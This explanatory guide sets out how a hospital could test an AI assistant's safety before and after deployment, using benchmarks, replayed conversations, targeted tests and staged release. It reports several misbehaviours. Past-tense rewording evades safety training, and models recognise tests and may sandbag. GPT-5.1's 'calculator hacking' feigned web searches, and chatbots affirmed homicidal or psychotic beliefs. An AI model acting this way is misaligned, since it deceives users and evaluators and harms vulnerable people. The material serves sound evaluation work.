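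| Narrow coverage | The benchmark has no questions about children's doses | Topics in the benchmark against topics in real conversations |
| Unrepresentative prompts | A tenth of the benchmark is medical, but most staff requests are | The overall score against a score weighted by actual use |
| Evaluation awareness | The model treats a bare harmful request as a test | The same request alone and inside an ordinary conversation |
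| The adopter's own changes | The hospital adds instructions or fine-tunes the model | The same prompts before and after the change |

Narrow coverage means the test leaves out situations in which the model fails, and even a small change in wording can create one. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and Flammarion in which putting harmful requests into the past tense got around the model's safety training. Narrow coverage, rather than contamination, may explain why the guard models did so much worse on new prompts.

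A test that covers every kind of request can still mislead if it includes them in different proportions from those in use. In the invented exchange with the developer, the model refused 77.5% of the medical requests and 96.9% of the others. If 80% of the harmful requests at the hospital are medical, the expected refusal rate there is 0.8 × 77.5% + 0.2 × 96.9%, or about 81%. The published 95% was an accurate count, and the different mix of requests is enough to explain the gap without contamination.

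Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had separate runs of GPT-5.2 read that model's conversations and decide whether each was a test. These runs labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

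Prior exposure can't easily explain this result, because two of the tests were private. The detector seemed to rely mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". A held-out test therefore doesn't prevent evaluation awareness if it still looks like a test.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested unless asked. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating on a task. It did so in 0.018% of ordinary conversations. A monitoring model also judged that such thoughts influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations. These results are reason to worry about alignment scores, though they don't show how far any one score is off, or in which direction. A model may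 behave better under test, or it may hide an ability, which Bengio and colleagues call "sandbagging".

### Changes the adopter makes

The hospital will write its own instructions for the model it buys, connect the assistant to its guidelines and records, and perhaps fine-tune the model on its own letters and protocols. Any of these changes could affect safety, so a third-party score for the developer's chatbot doesn't carry over to the hospital's assistant.

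Fine-tuning is the change with the clearest evidence of harm. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that it can remove a model's safety training even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. They think most well-meaning developers who fine-tune a model don't realise it has become less safe. In their initial experiments, safety measurements varied surprisingly widely when they made seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

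Comparing the original model with one fine-tuned copy is therefore not enough. Suppose the original refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the hospital fine-tunes three copies on the same data with different random settings. If the copies refuse 93%, 88% and 79%, testing only the first would make fine-tuning look nearly harmless. The hospital should report all three results, repeat each test because replies vary from run to run, and then test the exact copy it plans to use. If the results vary this much, it should ask whether it needs fine-tuning at all, since written instructions and a search tool may be enough.

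Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the damage that fine-tuning can do. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A hospital could easily want a warmer assistant without considering that the change might affect safety.

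### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Coverage, proportions and evaluation awareness all improve if the test consists of real conversations. Williams and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea, which they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model, choose user messages at random, and keep each conversation up to that message.
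2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade each reply with fixed instructions, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade live conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

They applied it to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. They finalised those forecasts after the release but before looking at the live results. They analysed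 the earlier releases retrospectively.

The main comparison was with the difficult prompts OpenAI uses in its system cards, which are real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. A simpler alternative was to assume each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

| What the forecast had to get right | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
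| Direction of change, all comparable cases | 20 of 27 | Difficult prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | Difficult prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | Previous rate: 9 of 20 |

The 92% in the first row is encouraging, but it rests on 13 cases. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where no release failed on any of those prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, deployment simulation scores 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 of 10, a much smaller gap. Difficult prompts show how a model behaves under strain, and they shouldn't be expected to show how often such strain occurs.

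The method also finds misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-5.1 had developed a habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have revealed this before release. But one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, is weak evidence of how many others the search would miss.

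### Where the forecasts failed

Deployment simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rates no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, although it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate was steadier. An adopter that already runs a similar model should therefore start from that model's record and use the simulation mainly to find out what will change.

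The largest error was also for calculator hacking. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The large errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and live conditions, and much less from changes in what users asked. If the simulated conditions had matched the live ones perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the live version, and say they have since fixed this.

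OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, with its own graders and data that outsiders can't see. However, the team published its predictions and scoring rules in advance, and reported that a copying error had favoured the method and that correcting it weakened the result. The method forecast rates better than difficult prompts did, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the team does not treat it as confirmed because they corrected errors after seeing the outcomes. An independent trial at another company would be much stronger evidence.

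Outsiders can try the method on public conversations, but the results are weaker. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, for each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning, which may make them slightly worse at grading deceptive behaviour. WildChat might also suit OpenAI's models better than other developers'. Public conversations are a reasonable starting point for someone with no data of their own, but the hospital can do better.

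### Replaying the hospital's own conversations

The hospital needs a random sample of past conversations that it has permission to use. If it already has an assistant, it can draw on those records. If not, messages to its pharmacy helpline or conversations from a small supervised pilot are a fair substitute. It should remove names and other identifying details, ask its data protection staff what the law allows, and have its no-training agreement with the developer in place first. Staff shouldn't pick out memorable cases, because the sample would then misrepresent ordinary use.

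For each conversation, the candidate model writes the next reply using the instructions, document search, safety filters and tools that the hospital plans to use. The calculator-hacking forecast suggests that small differences between the test setup and the hospital's can ruin the result. Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because a model under test must not change a real prescription.

Williams and colleagues faced the same difficulty with coding agents, and had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge shown a real and an imitated session mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator didn't have these resources, the rate was 11.6%. More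 simply, a hospital could connect the model to a test copy of its record system filled with invented patients.

The hospital should then grade the replies by rules that clinicians set in advance, as with the unseen prompts. A language model can grade thousands of replies, but its verdicts need checking. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a small study, found that how safe a medical model appeared depended on whether the grader was a model from the same provider or a person. The hospital should use a grader from a different company than the candidate model, and have clinicians read a random sample of the replies the grader passed, since missed failures do the most damage.

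In the same study, a program cut information from 50 medical conversations to test whether models would admit that something was missing. The cuts sometimes removed the user's request, or left a question the model could still answer properly. Someone should read any conversation a program has altered before the hospital counts the model's reply as a failure.

### How many conversations are enough

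Suppose the hospital replays 3,000 independent conversations and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 conversations this is about 0.1%. A service with 100,000 conversations a day could have up to 100 failures a day, even though the test found none. The last column of the table assumes that the hospital's assistant has 500 conversations a day.

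| Conversations with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at 100,000 conversations | Failures at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 1,000 | Up to 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 100 | Up to one every 2 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 10 | Up to one every 20 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 1 | Up to one every 200 days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But a small trial with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In *Conversational Medical AI* (2024), doctors supervised a medical chat service and judged none of 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, which still leaves an upper bound of 1%. They also marked one conversation as containing potentially dangerous inaccuracies, and counting it as a failure raises the bound to about 1.6%. The hospital has to decide what counts as a failure before it starts testing,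 because with so few failures, the classification of one conversation can change the result.

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent and that the grader catches every failure. Three thousand conversations from 30 staff members provide less evidence than 3,000 from different people, because each person tends to ask similar questions each time. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

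A sample of 3,000 is also far too small to repeat OpenAI's forecasts. At GPT-5.4's observed rate, calculator hacking would appear about once in 3,000 replies, and there would be a 35% chance of not seeing it. But the hospital is probably looking for more common failures. If its assistant gave unsafe answers at anything like the 5% to 13% rate in the physicians' review, a few hundred conversations would be enough to reveal the problem.

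### Rare, severe harms

Some harms are unacceptable even once in a million conversations, and random sampling is a poor way to find them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

The hospital can do better by testing the dangerous situation directly. Suppose that in one conversation in 10,000, a clinician has written down ten times the correct dose of insulin. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have a 74% chance of including no such case, so a test with no failures would be almost no evidence that the model catches this error. If staff instead write 300 different versions of the situation and the model catches the error every time, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 1%. Since the situation arises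 in one conversation in 10,000, that means at most one such failure in a million conversations, or one in about five and a half years at the hospital. Random sampling would need 3 million conversations with no failure to reach the same bound.

That figure depends on a guess about how often the situation arises, and on how closely the 300 versions resemble real cases. It also covers only the harm someone thought of. The most reliable way to write such tests is probably to insert the dangerous detail into real conversations and leave the rest unchanged. This also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test.

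Targeted tests also need to cover long conversations. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites cases in which a chatbot affirmed thoughts of homicide over more than 5,000 messages, or reinforced psychotic beliefs for weeks. Replaying a single reply can't show how such a conversation develops. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary and measured average rates of misbehaviour. This risk is probably small for a staff assistant. If the hospital later opens the assistant to patients, it should test whole conversations, with a person or another model playing a user whose condition gets worse.

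### Releasing in stages and monitoring

No replay can show how staff will change their habits once they have the assistant, so the hospital should limit the harm from early failures. At first, a clinician could approve every reply before anyone acts on it. One department could then use the assistant directly, with prompt review of each conversation. In *Conversational Medical AI*, doctors reviewed each message within 15 minutes, rated 45 of 1,265 as poor, and hid three more from patients. The hospital would open the assistant to everyone only after the single-department stage, and would then review a random sample of conversations.

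Each stage has to last long enough to be informative. If a tenth of the staff take part and have 50 conversations a day between them, the hospital needs 60 days to collect 3,000. A week without complaints covers at most 350 conversations, and many people don't complain.

The hospital can compare the assistant's failures in use with the forecast from the replay. Suppose the forecast was 2 minor failures per 1,000 conversations, and the first 1,000 contain 6. If the forecast were right, the chance of seeing 6 or more would be under 2%, so the hospital should pause and find out what differs from the replay. For severe harm it should set a stricter rule, such as stopping after one confirmed case. Someone needs the authority to switch the assistant off, and staff need to know how to work without it.

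Monitoring has to continue after the last stage because misbehaviour rates change over time. In OpenAI's data, they often varied more within a single release than between releases, though updates to the model's instructions may account for some of that. A weekly random sample can show a trend. Staff reports are better for finding rare failures, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many failures go unreported.

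*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) compares generative AI to medicines, whose unexpected side effects and unapproved uses are nearly impossible to predict before release. It also describes how a US incident database for medical devices revealed failures linked to patients' race, which led to new guidance on who to include in pre-approval trials. The hospital can use its own incidents in the same way. It should turn each confirmed failure into a targeted test with several wordings, then run those tests and replay recent conversations whenever the developer updates the model or the hospital changes its instructions or tools.
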